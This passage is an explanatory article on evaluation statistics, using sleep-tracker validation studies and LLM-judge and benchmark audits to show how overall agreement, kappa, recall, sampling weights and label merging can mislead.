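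An overall figure can also hide how much people disagree. The six raters' alpha for the reasons in commit messages was a respectable 0.69, but their ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for half of the messages. On this contested half, GPT-4 agreed with the pooled label at 0.63, while people agreed with each other at 0.40. GPT-4's lead over the fair baseline of 0.57 is much smaller and isn't statistically significant.

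Even with the fair baseline, the comparison on contested code summaries was skewed. GPT-4-turbo still led people by 0.43 on content in both programming languages. But these summaries were chosen because all three raters had given them different scores, so the raters' agreement was bound to be poor. GPT-4-turbo's scores played no part in the choice.

He and colleagues tested this explanation by putting a person in the judge's place and letting the other two raters determine which summaries were contested. That person led by 0.48 on the Java summaries and 0.39 on the Python ones, while the judge, GPT-4-turbo, led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. The method produces a lead even for an ordinary human rater, so the judge's lead isn't evidence of better judgement.

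The same effect makes the judge look worse relative to humans on summaries where everyone agreed, because selecting those summaries guarantees perfect human agreement. To allow for this on commit messages, He and colleagues selected the cases on which five raters agreed, then compared the sixth rater with them. Human agreement fell from 1 to 0.93 for what had changed and to 0.76 for why, but GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower.

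Newer judges didn't do consistently better. He and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two methods that combine the verdicts of several AI agents. Each agreed with people more closely than the original judge did on at most four of the nine sets of ratings. The two multi-agent methods matched the human baseline on readability.

He and colleagues also propose a single score for ranking judges, Human-Ceiling Agreement, on which 0 means random scoring and 1 means agreeing with people as closely as they agree with each other. Suppose three people all give a summary 5 out of 5. A random scorer who uses every score equally often would miss by two points on average. A judge that gives it 4 misses by one, half as much. Human-Ceiling Agreement averages these reductions in error, with more weight on items where people agree and none where they agree no better than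 random scorers would. GPT-4 scored 0.75 and 0.87 on the two commit message ratings. A score above 1 means only that a judge is closer to the raters than they are to each other, which it can achieve by giving middling ratings.

Software can sometimes do better than people in a fair comparison. Bakker and colleagues compared each sleep scorer, and then their software, with the consensus of the other scorers. The software had the higher kappa on all three sets of recordings: 0.78 to 0.69, 0.74 to 0.67 and 0.75 to 0.67. Most of the researchers worked for Philips, which makes the software, but the design is sound. Unlike a wrist tracker, this software uses the same brain waves as the scorers. Training on labels from 30 experts at eight laboratories may also have kept it from picking up the habits of any one of them.

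The fair baseline needs more raters than many AI evaluations have. He and colleagues advise at least four, because holding one out of three leaves only two ratings, and their median cancels little of the individual error. They also recommend publishing every rater's labels, since readers can't reconstruct the baseline from pooled labels.

### Label enough cases of the rare category

Even perfect human labels say little about a category that hardly occurs in the sample. A random sample of 300 outputs contains about 15 cases of a category that makes up 5 percent of outputs. If the grader finds 12 of them, its recall is 80 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from 55 to 93 percent. This is a Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples. For a share p of n cases, with z = 1.96, its limits are

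(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is 0.8 and n is 15, the number of cases in the category. The other 285 outputs don't help to estimate recall, and narrowing the interval by random sampling takes a lot of labelling:

| Random outputs labelled | Cases of the category | Found by the grader | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 12 | 55–93% |
| 1,200 | 60 | 48 | 68–88% |
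| 3,000 | 150 | 120 | 73–86% |

It is cheaper to sample more heavily where the category is likely to occur. Suppose a grader checks 10,000 outputs for policy violations and flags 500. People then label 110 of the flagged outputs and 190 of the others, again 300 in all:

| Group | Outputs | Labelled | True violations found | Outputs each label represents | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
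| Flagged | 500 | 110 | 88 | 4.55 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 190 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

The labelled sample now contains 90 violations instead of about 15, but it no longer resembles the full set. Without weighting, the sample gives a violation rate of 30 percent and a grader recall of 88/90, or 98 percent. Weighting each label by the number of outputs it represents gives a violation rate of 5 percent and a recall of 400/500, or 80 percent. Weighting also raises overall agreement from 92 percent to 98 percent.

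The weights have to be applied to the counts, before any division. The grader found every violation in the flagged group and none in the other, so recall is 100 percent in the first group and zero in the second. Averaging these by group size would give a recall of 5 percent.

In this example, the extra flagged cases help much more with precision than with recall. Precision is 88/110, or 80 percent, with an interval of 72 to 86 percent. The recall estimate depends on the two violations that the grader missed, each of which stands for 50. If people had found one instead of two, the estimate would have been 89 percent, and if they had found three, it would have been 73 percent. To measure recall well, evaluators need to find more of the violations the grader missed.

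A grader that gives scores makes this easier, because the cases it misses tend to lie just below the cut-off. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes a language model that picks out paragraphs about wages from notes of meetings with firms. The model selected only 7 percent of paragraphs, so a random sample of 600 would have contained about 42 selected ones. The bank instead drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands and reweighted the results. In 1,000 simulated repetitions, both methods gave the right recall on average, but the spread of the estimates fell from 0.034 with random sampling to 0.014 with score bands. The spread for precision fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

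Weights can depend on several features. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents from two websites. One site supplied 64.4 percent of the add-ons but only half of the sample, so each of its add-ons received a weight of 0.644/0.50 = 1.29, and each add-on from the other site received 0.71. The study also sampled more heavily from add-ons that contained scripts, and multiplied the two weights together. Multiplying is exact only if scripts are equally common on both sites. Otherwise, each combination of site and script needs its own weight.

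The score that guides the sampling doesn't have to be accurate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a risk score to choose which content to label, but never as a label. Content twice as likely to enter the sample counts half as much in the estimate. A poor risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, provided that every item has some chance of selection. If evaluators labelled only the outputs a grader had flagged, they would never see the violations it missed, so they couldn't estimate its recall however they weighted the labels.

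## Measure each category separately: why sleep is found and wake is missed

Evaluators can calculate recall separately for each category if each has enough reference labels. Validation studies of wrist trackers usually find a recall above 90 percent for sleep and about half that or less for wake. Overall agreement can still be high because a night contains far more sleep than wakefulness. The gap in recall comes from how trackers turn movement into labels.

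### The Cole-Kripke rule

Cole, Kripke and colleagues (1992) published one of the most widely used rules for actigraphy in *Automatic Sleep/Wake Identification From Wrist Activity*. They recorded 41 people overnight with an actigraph and polysomnography at the same time, 23 of whom had sleep or psychiatric disorders. They tuned their rules on 20 of the 41 and tested them on the other 21, where the labels matched polysomnography about 88 percent of the time.

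The rule labels one minute at a time, using movement counts from seven minutes: the minute itself, the four before it and the two after it. In one version, each minute's count A is the higher of the counts from two 30-second halves. The rule then calculates

D = 0.0001 × (50A₋₄ + 30A₋₃ + 14A₋₂ + 28A₋₁ + 121A₀ + 8A₊₁ + 50A₊₂)

and labels the minute as sleep if D is below 1 and as wake otherwise. Anyone copying the formula should check the central weight, which Panesar and colleagues misprint as "12l". Two open-source implementations, *Apply the Cole-Kripke algorithm* and BioPsyKit, both use 121. With 12 in its place, movement in the minute being scored would matter less than movement two minutes later.

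This table applies the rule to invented counts from two people awake in bed, one restless and one lying nearly still.

| Minute | Weight | Restless: count | Weight × count | Nearly still: count | Weight × count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four before | 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Three before | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two before | 14 | 60 | 840 | 5 | 70 |
| One before | 28 | 20 | 560 | 0 | 0 |
| Minute being scored | 121 | 70 | 8,470 | 10 | 1,210 |
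| One after | 8 | 30 | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Two after | 50 | 10 | 500 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Sum | | | 12,610 | | 2,280 |
| D | | | 1.26 (wake) | | 0.23 (sleep) |

The second person gets the wrong label. A sleeper who shifted an arm could produce the same seven counts, and the rule uses only those counts. When there is no movement in the other six minutes, the rule labels the scored minute wake only if its count is at least 83.

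According to *PSG Validation of minute-to-minute scoring for sleep and wake periods*, a test of a consumer device, the Cole-Kripke method labels time in bed as sleep by default, unless movement is strong or long enough to suggest otherwise. *Supplementing sleep actigraphy with button pressing while awake* reports that this works badly for people who lie awake without moving for long periods, which is common in insomnia. One remedy is to collect another kind of evidence that the person is awake, such as button presses.

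The threshold also depends on the device, because manufacturers count movement in different units. According to the software documentation for *BaseRaw.CK*, Cole and colleagues validated their rule on devices in "zero-crossing mode", which counts how often the movement signal crosses zero. For ActiGraph devices, *Apply the Cole-Kripke algorithm* first divides the counts by 100 and caps them at 300. Without a suitable conversion, the same weights could label far too much or far too little of the night as wake.

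Many researchers then apply a second set of rules that change some sleep labels to wake. For example, if at least four minutes of wake come before a minute of sleep, that minute also becomes wake. These rules can correct the label of a still moment in a restless period, but they can't help if the person lies still throughout. When Panesar and colleagues applied them, the accuracy of the Cole-Kripke rule rose only from 80 to 81 percent.

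### The classic test of actigraphy

*Measuring sleep* (Marino and colleagues, 2013) compared actigraphy with polysomnography on 232,849 epochs from 77 people, including healthy adults, people with chronic insomnia and 23 night workers who slept during the day. Recall was 96.5 percent for sleep and 32.9 percent for wake, and overall agreement was 86.3 percent. Gender, insomnia and the time of day changed each figure by less than four percentage points, so the low recall of wake wasn't limited to one of these groups.

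These three figures imply that about 84 percent of the epochs were sleep, since 0.965 × 0.84 + 0.329 × 0.16 = 0.863. The actigraphs therefore labelled roughly 25,000 wake epochs, or more than 200 hours, as sleep.

The nightly totals were closer. Polysomnography recorded an average of 49.1 minutes of wakefulness after sleep onset, and actigraphy recorded 36.8. Marino and colleagues concluded that actigraphy is useful for estimating total sleep time and wakefulness after sleep onset in field studies, with some limitations in detecting wake. Their conclusion concerns totals, and missing two thirds of the wake epochs is a much more serious limitation for someone who wants to know when a person was awake.

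### One night, and a device with no sensor

Suppose someone spends eight hours in bed, or 960 epochs, and sleeps for 90 percent of them. A tracker has a recall of 95 percent for sleep and 40 percent for wake. The confusion matrix below shows the average result for such a night, so some counts have decimals.

| | Tracker: sleep | Tracker: wake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysomnography: sleep | 820.8 | 43.2 | 864 |
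| Polysomnography: wake | 57.6 | 38.4 | 96 |
| Total | 878.4 | 81.6 | 960 |

The tracker labels 820.8 + 38.4 = 859.2 epochs correctly, so overall agreement is 89.5 percent. It counts 14.4 more epochs of sleep than there were, which makes total sleep time about 7 minutes too long. But it misses 29 of the 48 minutes of wakefulness, and more than half of the epochs it labels wake are actually sleep.

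A device that has no sensor and labels every epoch as sleep would be right 90 percent of the time, so its overall agreement would be higher than the tracker's.

Finally, suppose the tracker's manufacturer lowers the threshold for wake. Recall of wake rises to 60 percent, but recall of sleep falls to 90 percent because the tracker now labels more movements during sleep as wake. The table compares all three cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls.

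| | Original tracker | Every epoch labelled sleep | Lower threshold for wake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of sleep | 95% | 100% | 90% |
| Recall of wake | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Precision of wake | 47% | – | 40% |
| Overall agreement | 89.5% | 90% | 87% |
| Error in total sleep time | +7 min | +48 min | −24 min |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 50% | 75% |

The original tracker's chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.915 + 0.1 × 0.085 = 0.832, so its kappa is (0.895 − 0.832) / (1 − 0.832), or about 0.38. The device with no sensor does no better than chance, so its kappa is 0.

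The device with no sensor has the highest overall agreement. The original tracker has the smallest error in total sleep time, while the tracker with the lower threshold has the highest kappa and balanced accuracy. A manufacturer that tuned the tracker for overall agreement would reject the lower threshold, because it correctly identifies 19 more epochs of wake but 43 fewer epochs of sleep.

With these proportions of sleep and wake, a tracker that recalls 95 percent of sleep must recall more than 45 percent of wake to beat the device with no sensor. Below 45 percent, the time asleep that it mislabels exceeds the time awake that it detects. Reports should therefore compare overall agreement with a baseline, the score from giving every case the most common label.

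The baseline can change how a result looks. In the study by Marino and colleagues, labelling everything as sleep would have scored about 84 percent, only two points below actigraphy. The five rules that Panesar and colleagues tested were 78 to 80 percent accurate, but only about 55 percent of the minutes in their data were sleep, so the rules beat the baseline by more than 20 points. The Panesar study therefore gives stronger evidence that actigraphy can tell sleep from wake, despite its lower accuracy.

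### Newer trackers still miss wake

Newer trackers have optical pulse sensors, which add information that movement alone doesn't provide, because the heart behaves differently in different stages of sleep. Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, tested whether this added information is enough. They recorded 62 adults, including healthy people and patients with suspected sleep apnea, for one night in a hospital sleep laboratory. Each participant wore two to four of the devices.

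| Device | People | Recall of sleep | Recall of wake | Kappa | Mean error in total sleep time | Wake after sleep onset: device / polysomnography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 20 | 96% | 52% | 0.53 | +20 min | 37 / 58 min |
| Fitbit Sense | 37 | 93% | 49% | 0.42 | +6 min | 42 / 54 min |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | 39 | 92% | 48% | 0.41 | +11 min | 47 / 64 min |
| Whoop 4.0 | 40 | 94% | 40% | 0.37 | +24 min | 42 / 61 min |
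| Withings Scanwatch | 41 | 94% | 31% | 0.22 | +40 min | 16 / 64 min |
| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | 25 | 96% | 29% | 0.21 | +38 min | 4 / 42 min |

Recall of sleep hardly distinguishes the devices. The Garmin had the second-highest recall of sleep but the lowest recall of wake. It recorded an average of 4 minutes of wakefulness after sleep onset, when the true average was 42. The kappas seem to cover the devices' full sets of sleep stages, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.38 in the example.

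Based on the average recalls and sleep times, the Apple Watch would agree with polysomnography on about 89 percent of epochs if the only labels were sleep and wake, five points above the baseline of labelling everything as sleep. The Garmin would agree on about 86 percent, only one point above its baseline. The Apple Watch result comes from 20 people, because data from another 15 were missing or incomplete.

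Average recall is also a poor guide to how well a device will detect one person's wakefulness. Depending on the device, the standard deviation between people was 17 to 26 percentage points for recall of wake and 4 to 11 points for recall of sleep. A Fitbit Sense that detects half of wakefulness on average could easily detect a quarter of it in one person and three quarters in another.

### LLM judges that accept almost everything

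An LLM judge that rarely rejects anything has the same problem as a tracker that rarely detects wake. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14, marking every comment valid or invalid. People had also labelled every comment from six of the models.

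Most of the judges recognised more than 96 percent of the valid comments, but they typically caught less than 25 percent of the invalid ones. Overall agreement did not show this because only 453 of the 5,973 comments with human labels were invalid. A judge that recognised exactly 96 percent of the valid comments and 25 percent of the invalid ones would agree with people on 90.6 percent of all comments, which is less than the 92.4 percent it would get by marking every comment as valid.

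Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recall of invalid comments, 53.5 percent, but the lowest recall of valid ones, 83.8 percent. Its overall agreement would be only about 81.5 percent. A developer who chose a judge by overall agreement would probably reject Gemini, even though it caught more than twice as many invalid comments as the typical judge.

Movement counts may contain no sign of quiet wakefulness, but the LLM judges had the student's program, a corrected version and the test results. Better judges could therefore catch more invalid comments from the same information. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their recalls aren't a good guide to what current models can do. A developer using a newer judge needs to measure both recalls again.

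The two recalls determine how a judge's errors affect the score. If g is the share of comments that are truly valid, v⁺ is the judge's recall of valid comments and v⁻ is its recall of invalid ones, the share it marks as valid is

P = g × v⁺ + (1 − g) × (1 − v⁻).

The first part is the valid comments the judge accepts, and the second is the invalid comments it accepts. The last column below shows the formula's result for a judge with recalls of 96 and 25 percent.

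| Model that wrote the feedback | Comments | Invalid | Truly valid | Share the judge would mark valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 911 | 123 | 86.5% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 873 | 40 | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,230 | 88 | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1,019 | 66 | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Qwen Coder Plus | 894 | 64 | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 1,046 | 72 | 93.1% | 94.6% |

The judge's score would be nearly right for Claude 3 Opus but almost seven points too favorable for GPT-4, shrinking the difference between them from 8.9 points to 1.9. The models stay in the same order here because the calculation uses the same recalls for every model, but with such small gaps, slightly different recalls could reverse the order.

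The largest error by a single judge was an underestimate of 17.6 points. That judge marked 75.2 percent of Qwen Coder Plus's comments as valid, when the true share was 92.8 percent.

### Votes and corrections

A developer with several judges can let them vote. Jain and colleagues first accepted a comment if at least 8 of the 14 judges marked it valid. The largest error for any of the six models was 14.8 points, not much better than the worst single judge's. But 9.7 percent of the verdicts were missing or unusable, often because a judge hadn't followed the required format. A missing vote had the same effect as a vote against the comment. After Jain and colleagues repaired most of these verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points, so much of the original error came from formatting problems.

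Majority voting still caught only 19.2 percent of the invalid comments, so Jain and colleagues tried a "minority veto", which rejects a comment if at least four judges mark it invalid. The veto caught 30.9 percent of invalid comments, accepted 95.5 percent of valid ones, and reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. They chose the threshold of four using the same human labels, so the result may be somewhat optimistic for new models.

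The veto estimates the share of valid comments much better than it identifies the invalid ones. At these recalls, it would wrongly accept about 313 invalid comments and wrongly reject about 248 valid ones, so its count of valid comments would be only 65 too high. Only about 36 percent of the comments it rejected would be invalid. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges, so no way of counting the votes could identify them.

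To improve the estimated shares further, Jain and colleagues used the formula in reverse. Each pair of model and judge gives one observed share of comments marked valid, or 196 in all. The 42 unknowns are the true share of valid comments for each of the 14 models and two recalls for each of the 14 judges. They used regression to find the values that best reproduce the observed shares while staying close to the human labels where these exist.

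Without any human labels, the regression had a maximum error of 15.8 points. The observed shares alone don't contain enough information. If a judge marks 93 percent of a model's comments as valid, the judge could be perfect and 93 percent of the comments could be valid. The judge could also have a recall of 96 percent for valid comments and 25 percent for invalid ones, in which case only 86.5 percent of the comments are valid.

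With human labels for one model, the regression matched the best voting method, and with labels for five, its error fell to 1.2 points. Calibrating on five of the six models left only one for each test, so the 1.2 points are the average of six separate errors, while the veto's 2.8 points are the largest of six. Comparing an average with a maximum exaggerates the regression's lead, but with labels for at least four models, even the regression's worst maximum error was below that of the best voting method.

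The regression assumes that a judge's recalls are the same for every model it assesses, but the veto's results suggest that this isn't quite true. If its recalls had been 95.5 and 30.9 percent on GPT-4's comments, the veto would have overestimated GPT-4's score by 5.4 points. Its largest reported error was 2.8 points, so at least one of the recalls must have been different for GPT-4. A developer who corrects a new model's score this way should still have people label some of that model's outputs.

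### Tests that reject correct solutions

A test suite can make the opposite error and reject correct outputs. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code without seeing the tests. Its solution counts as correct only if it passes every test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4 percent of them, or 82 problems:

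| Flaw | Share of audited problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem of the first kind, a tool for drawing diagrams of code needs to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a solution that works but gives the function another name fails at the import. In a problem of the second kind, the description covers one bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

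Test suites differ from the LLM judges partly in their default label. The judges accepted most comments unless they found a fault, while a test suite rejects a solution unless it passes every test, so small errors in individual tests can add up. If each of 20 tests had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a correct solution, only about 82 percent (0.99²⁰) of correct solutions would pass.

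The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark, but the full number could be higher, since the audit covered only problems that o3 often failed. For the same reason, the audit is a poor check for tests that are too lenient. If a problem's tests accept incorrect solutions, models tend to pass, so the audit would probably have left that problem out. To measure recall of incorrect solutions, engineers would also need to review solutions that passed.

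The audit doesn't give the recall of correct solutions either, because it counted flawed problems and not the correct solutions that failed.

A model can sometimes solve even a flawed problem, because it may have seen the original solution during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems its researchers considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled approximately which version of the software introduced this parameter.

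OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, now marks it as flawed. Strict tests would lower every model's score, but they would lower it less for a model that has memorized the names and features the tests require. A model trained on the original fixes can therefore score higher than another model that writes equally good code.

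## Count the categories: how agreement falls when two labels become four

The rules and judges so far had only two labels. Most trackers on sale also divide sleep into light, deep and REM, and their agreement with polysomnography falls steeply when they do. Labeling an epoch of deep sleep "light" counts as correct when the only categories are sleep and wake, but as an error when there are four.

### Six devices on the same nights

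Miller and colleagues calculated agreement with two labels and with four from the same recordings, so the two calculations differ only in their labels. The last two columns give each device's error in total sleep time.

| Device | Number of labels | Agreement on sleep/wake | Kappa | Agreement on all labels | Kappa | Mean error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garmin | 4 | 89% | 0.35 | 50% | 0.25 | +43.8 min | 45.3 min |
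| Polar | 4 | 87% | 0.44 | 51% | 0.28 | −0.8 min | 31.2 min |
| WHOOP | 4 | 86% | 0.44 | 60% | 0.44 | −12.2 min | 30.3 min |
| Oura | 4 | 89% | 0.51 | 61% | 0.43 | +1.5 min | 29.0 min |
| Apple Watch | 3 | 88% | 0.30 | 53% | 0.20 | +39.5 min | 48.1 min |
| Somfit | 5 | 87% | 0.48 | 65% | 0.52 | −5.5 min | 33.7 min |

With two labels, the six devices' agreement rates are within three points of each other. Their recalls imply that about 87 percent of the epochs were sleep, so a device that labelled every epoch as sleep would have agreed about as often. With four labels, the range widens to 15 points and the order changes. Garmin ties for the highest agreement on sleep and wake but has the lowest on four labels. WHOOP has the lowest agreement on sleep and wake but is within a point of Oura on four labels.

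Polar's average total sleep time was the closest to the laboratory value, differing by less than a minute, but on a typical night it was off by about half an hour. When it had to identify the sleep stage as well, it was among the worst devices, agreeing with polysomnography on barely half of the epochs, with a kappa of 0.28.

Even Polar's total was unreliable for people who slept badly. Miller and colleagues estimated the range that should contain 95 percent of its errors, which was about 17 minutes either way for the best sleepers and more than three hours either way for the worst.

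Miller and colleagues conclude that all six devices are valid for measuring total sleep time outside the laboratory. But they also cite a threshold for clinical use, a mean absolute error under 30 minutes, which only Oura meets. WHOOP, Polar and Somfit come close. Garmin and the Apple Watch app overestimated sleep by about 40 minutes on average, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that all six are valid.

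For sleep stages, they say that all six devices need improvement, though they suggest that Oura, WHOOP and Somfit could track lasting changes in a person's stages. That would work only if each device's errors stayed about the same from night to night, which a study with one night per person can't test.

The method also affects the figures. The researchers shifted each device's record by up to two and a half minutes to correct for clocks that were slightly out of step, and kept the shift with the highest agreement, which favours the devices a little. The Apple Watch and Oura data came in five-minute blocks, so one label covered ten epochs. The Apple Watch results also depend on the third-party app. A later model did much better in the hospital study by Schyvens and colleagues.

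### Merging labels never lowers agreement

Most of Polar's lost agreement comes from confusing one kind of sleep with another. Each row below shows how it labelled the epochs of one reference category:

| Polysomnography | Polar: wake | Polar: light | Polar: deep | Polar: REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 51% | 31% | 5% | 13% |
| Light (N1 or N2) | 9% | 60% | 14% | 17% |
| Deep (N3) | 7% | 53% | 33% | 7% |
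| REM | 5% | 43% | 3% | 49% |

Polar labelled more of the deep sleep "light" than "deep". If light, deep and REM all become "sleep", those errors disappear. The share of epochs with the right label is then 91 percent (60 + 14 + 17) for light sleep, 93 percent for deep sleep and 95 percent for REM.

Merging categories never lowers overall agreement. If the measure and the reference gave an epoch the same label before the merger, their labels still match afterwards, because both are renamed in the same way. If their labels differed, they now match only if both belong to the same merged category. Agreement therefore rises by the share of epochs where this happens. If all the categories are merged into one, agreement is 100 percent.

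How much agreement rises depends on which labels are merged. The next table applies Polar's error rates to a night that is 13 percent wake, with sleep split in the typical proportions of half light, a quarter deep and a quarter REM. This mix reproduces the measured agreement of 51 percent for four labels and 87 percent for two. The baseline is again the share of the most common label.

| Labels | Agreement | Baseline | Kappa |
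|---|---|---|---|
| Wake, light, deep, REM | 51% | 44% | 0.28 |
| Wake, light, deep + REM | 53% | 44% | 0.22 |
| Wake, light + REM, deep | 67% | 65% | 0.32 |
| Wake, light + deep, REM | 68% | 65% | 0.37 |
| Wake, sleep | 87% | 87% | 0.43 |

A manufacturer with these results could report three-label agreement of 53, 67 or 68 percent for the same device, depending on which two stages it merged. Merging deep sleep with REM adds only two points, because Polar seldom mislabels one as the other, while merging deep with light sleep adds 17, because Polar labelled so much deep sleep as light. But merging deep with light also raises the baseline, so the device's 68 percent is only three points above it.

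Kappa can rise or fall when the number of labels changes. Merging deep sleep and REM raises chance agreement from 32 to 39 percent, which is more than it raises actual agreement, so kappa falls. Somfit's measured kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.52 when the labels went from two to five, even though its agreement fell from 87 to 65 percent.

The rule about merging applies only to one set of paired labels, so a device with fewer labels won't necessarily agree more often than a different device with more. The three-label Apple Watch app did worse than both Oura and WHOOP. To compare devices fairly, researchers need to convert them to the same labels first. Somfit, for example, lost agreement by labelling 53 percent of N1 epochs as N2, an error the other devices couldn't make because they had no N1 label. Merging the two stages would add at least three points to Somfit's 65 percent, since N1 took up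 more than 35 minutes of the average night.

Merging is reasonable when the claim concerns only the merged categories. Someone estimating total sleep time, for example, does not need separate sleep stages. But researchers should choose the grouping to fit the claim before they see the confusion matrix. Yuan and colleagues observe that actigraphy researchers combine stages partly to improve agreement with polysomnography. They recommend always reporting all five stages and explaining which stages make up any merged category.

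### Four labels from movement alone

In the study by Miller and colleagues, the four devices with the usual four labels average 55.5 percent agreement. All four use a pulse sensor as well as movement, so this average does not measure the accuracy of actigraphy on four stages.

A larger collection of results has the same limitation. *Evaluating reliability in wearable devices for sleep staging* (Birrer, Elgendi and colleagues, 2024) covers 35 articles on 62 combinations of device and algorithm. Average accuracy was 87.2 percent with two labels (53 results), 69.7 percent with three (3 results) and 65.2 percent with four (9 results). All nine four-label results come from devices with pulse sensors.

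The three averages come from different sets of devices, so the differences between them don't measure the effect of adding labels. Measuring that effect requires results from the same devices with both numbers of labels. Seven of the entries have results for two and four labels, and their average falls from 90 to 63 percent, a drop of 27 points, compared with 22 in the published averages. Only Fedorin and colleagues (2019) have results for both three and four labels. Agreement in their study fell from 85 to 77 percent when they separated light from deep sleep.

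The nine results behind the 65.2 percent average also vary widely, so a buyer shouldn't expect 65 percent from any particular tracker. Four of them come from Miller and colleagues and average 55.5 percent, while the other five average 73 percent. Three of those five, at 69, 77 and 79 percent, come from researchers testing algorithms they had developed themselves.

When the only two labels are sleep and wake, a pulse sensor seems to make little difference. Devices that used movement alone averaged 86.7 percent agreement, and those that also had a pulse sensor averaged 87.8 percent, a gap that Birrer and colleagues found was not statistically significant. This comparison can't show whether pulse helps to separate the sleep stages, because they are all counted as sleep.

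In the review by Yuan and colleagues, only one study tested movement alone on the usual four labels. It had 12 participants and did not report percentage agreement. For each stage, it reported the probability that the algorithm would score a random epoch of that stage higher than a random epoch from the other stages, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results were 0.82 for wake, 0.64 for deep sleep, 0.58 for light sleep and 0.47 for REM, so this algorithm could recognise wake from movement but not REM.

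### Averages that look like overall agreement

Yuan and colleagues report a best accuracy of 42.5 percent on five stages. This is the plain average of the accuracies for each stage, not the share of epochs labeled correctly. It gives N1 as much weight as N2, although N2 typically fills nine times as much of the night.

The plain average can differ greatly from the share of epochs labeled correctly. Another study in the review, with 158 participants, had accuracies of 60.7 percent for wake, 1.0 for N1, 57.9 for N2, 27.9 for N3 and 17.5 for REM. Their plain average is 33 percent, but if these are recalls and the night has the same proportions as before, the algorithm would label about 40 percent of epochs correctly. The same calculation gives 44 percent for the study with the 42.5 percent average, so the gap between the two studies shrinks from more than nine points to about three.

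As a baseline, labelling every epoch N2 would be right for 39 percent of epochs, nearly as many as the algorithms, but its plain average would be only 20 percent. Movement therefore carries some information about the stages, even though it adds little to the share of epochs labelled correctly.

One study in the same review had three labels, with recalls of 27.9, 41.4 and 65.8 percent, but an "average" accuracy of 66.4 percent. Overall agreement is a weighted average of the recalls, so it can't exceed the highest one. The 66.4 is probably a different kind of average. The study may have treated each label as a separate yes-or-no test, such as "wake or not wake", and averaged the three accuracies.

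That kind of average makes a measure look much better. An epoch with the wrong label is an error in exactly two of the tests, the one for its true label and the one for the label it received, and it counts as correct in all the others. With k labels and overall agreement A, the average is

1 − 2(1 − A)/k.

With three labels, an average yes-or-no accuracy of 66.4 percent corresponds to overall agreement of about 50 percent, which is consistent with the recalls. Polar's 51 percent agreement on four labels would become 75.5 percent if scored as average yes-or-no accuracy. The gap between the two measures grows with the number of labels, so a classifier that sorted chatbot conversations into 24 topics and got half of them right would have an average yes-or-no accuracy of 96 percent.

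### Near misses on a five-level score

Unlike sleep stages, the scores that LLM judges give often have a natural order that makes some errors clearly smaller than others. If people give a 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, a judge that gives a 4 is closer than one that gives a 1, but exact agreement counts both as equally wrong.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, used such a score to test whether language models can work out a hidden equation by querying a simulator. The hidden equation is a published formula with new terms added. An LLM judge compares the model's formula with it and chooses one of five levels:

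| Score | What the model recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant, or an invalid formula |
| 0.25 | Relevant variables or trends |
| 0.5 | The published formula |
| 0.75 | The published formula and most of the added terms |
| 1 | The complete hidden equation |

Five experts scored 135 of the formulas without seeing the judge's scores. The judge matched the experts' pooled score on 90 of them, or 66.7 percent. It was off by one level on 43 and by more than one on two, so 98.5 percent of its scores were within one level of the experts'.

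Huang and colleagues argue that exact agreement understates how good the judge is, and they report quadratic-weighted kappa instead. This version of kappa squares the distance between two scores, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. It is

1 − (average squared distance) / (average squared distance expected by chance).

If both of the larger errors were two levels, the average squared distance is (43 × 1 + 2 × 4)/135, or about 0.38. The reported kappa of 0.84 then implies that unrelated scores would have had an average squared distance of about 2.4. The judge almost never gave the lowest score. If the sample was spread evenly over the four upper levels, ordinary kappa would be much lower, about 0.56.

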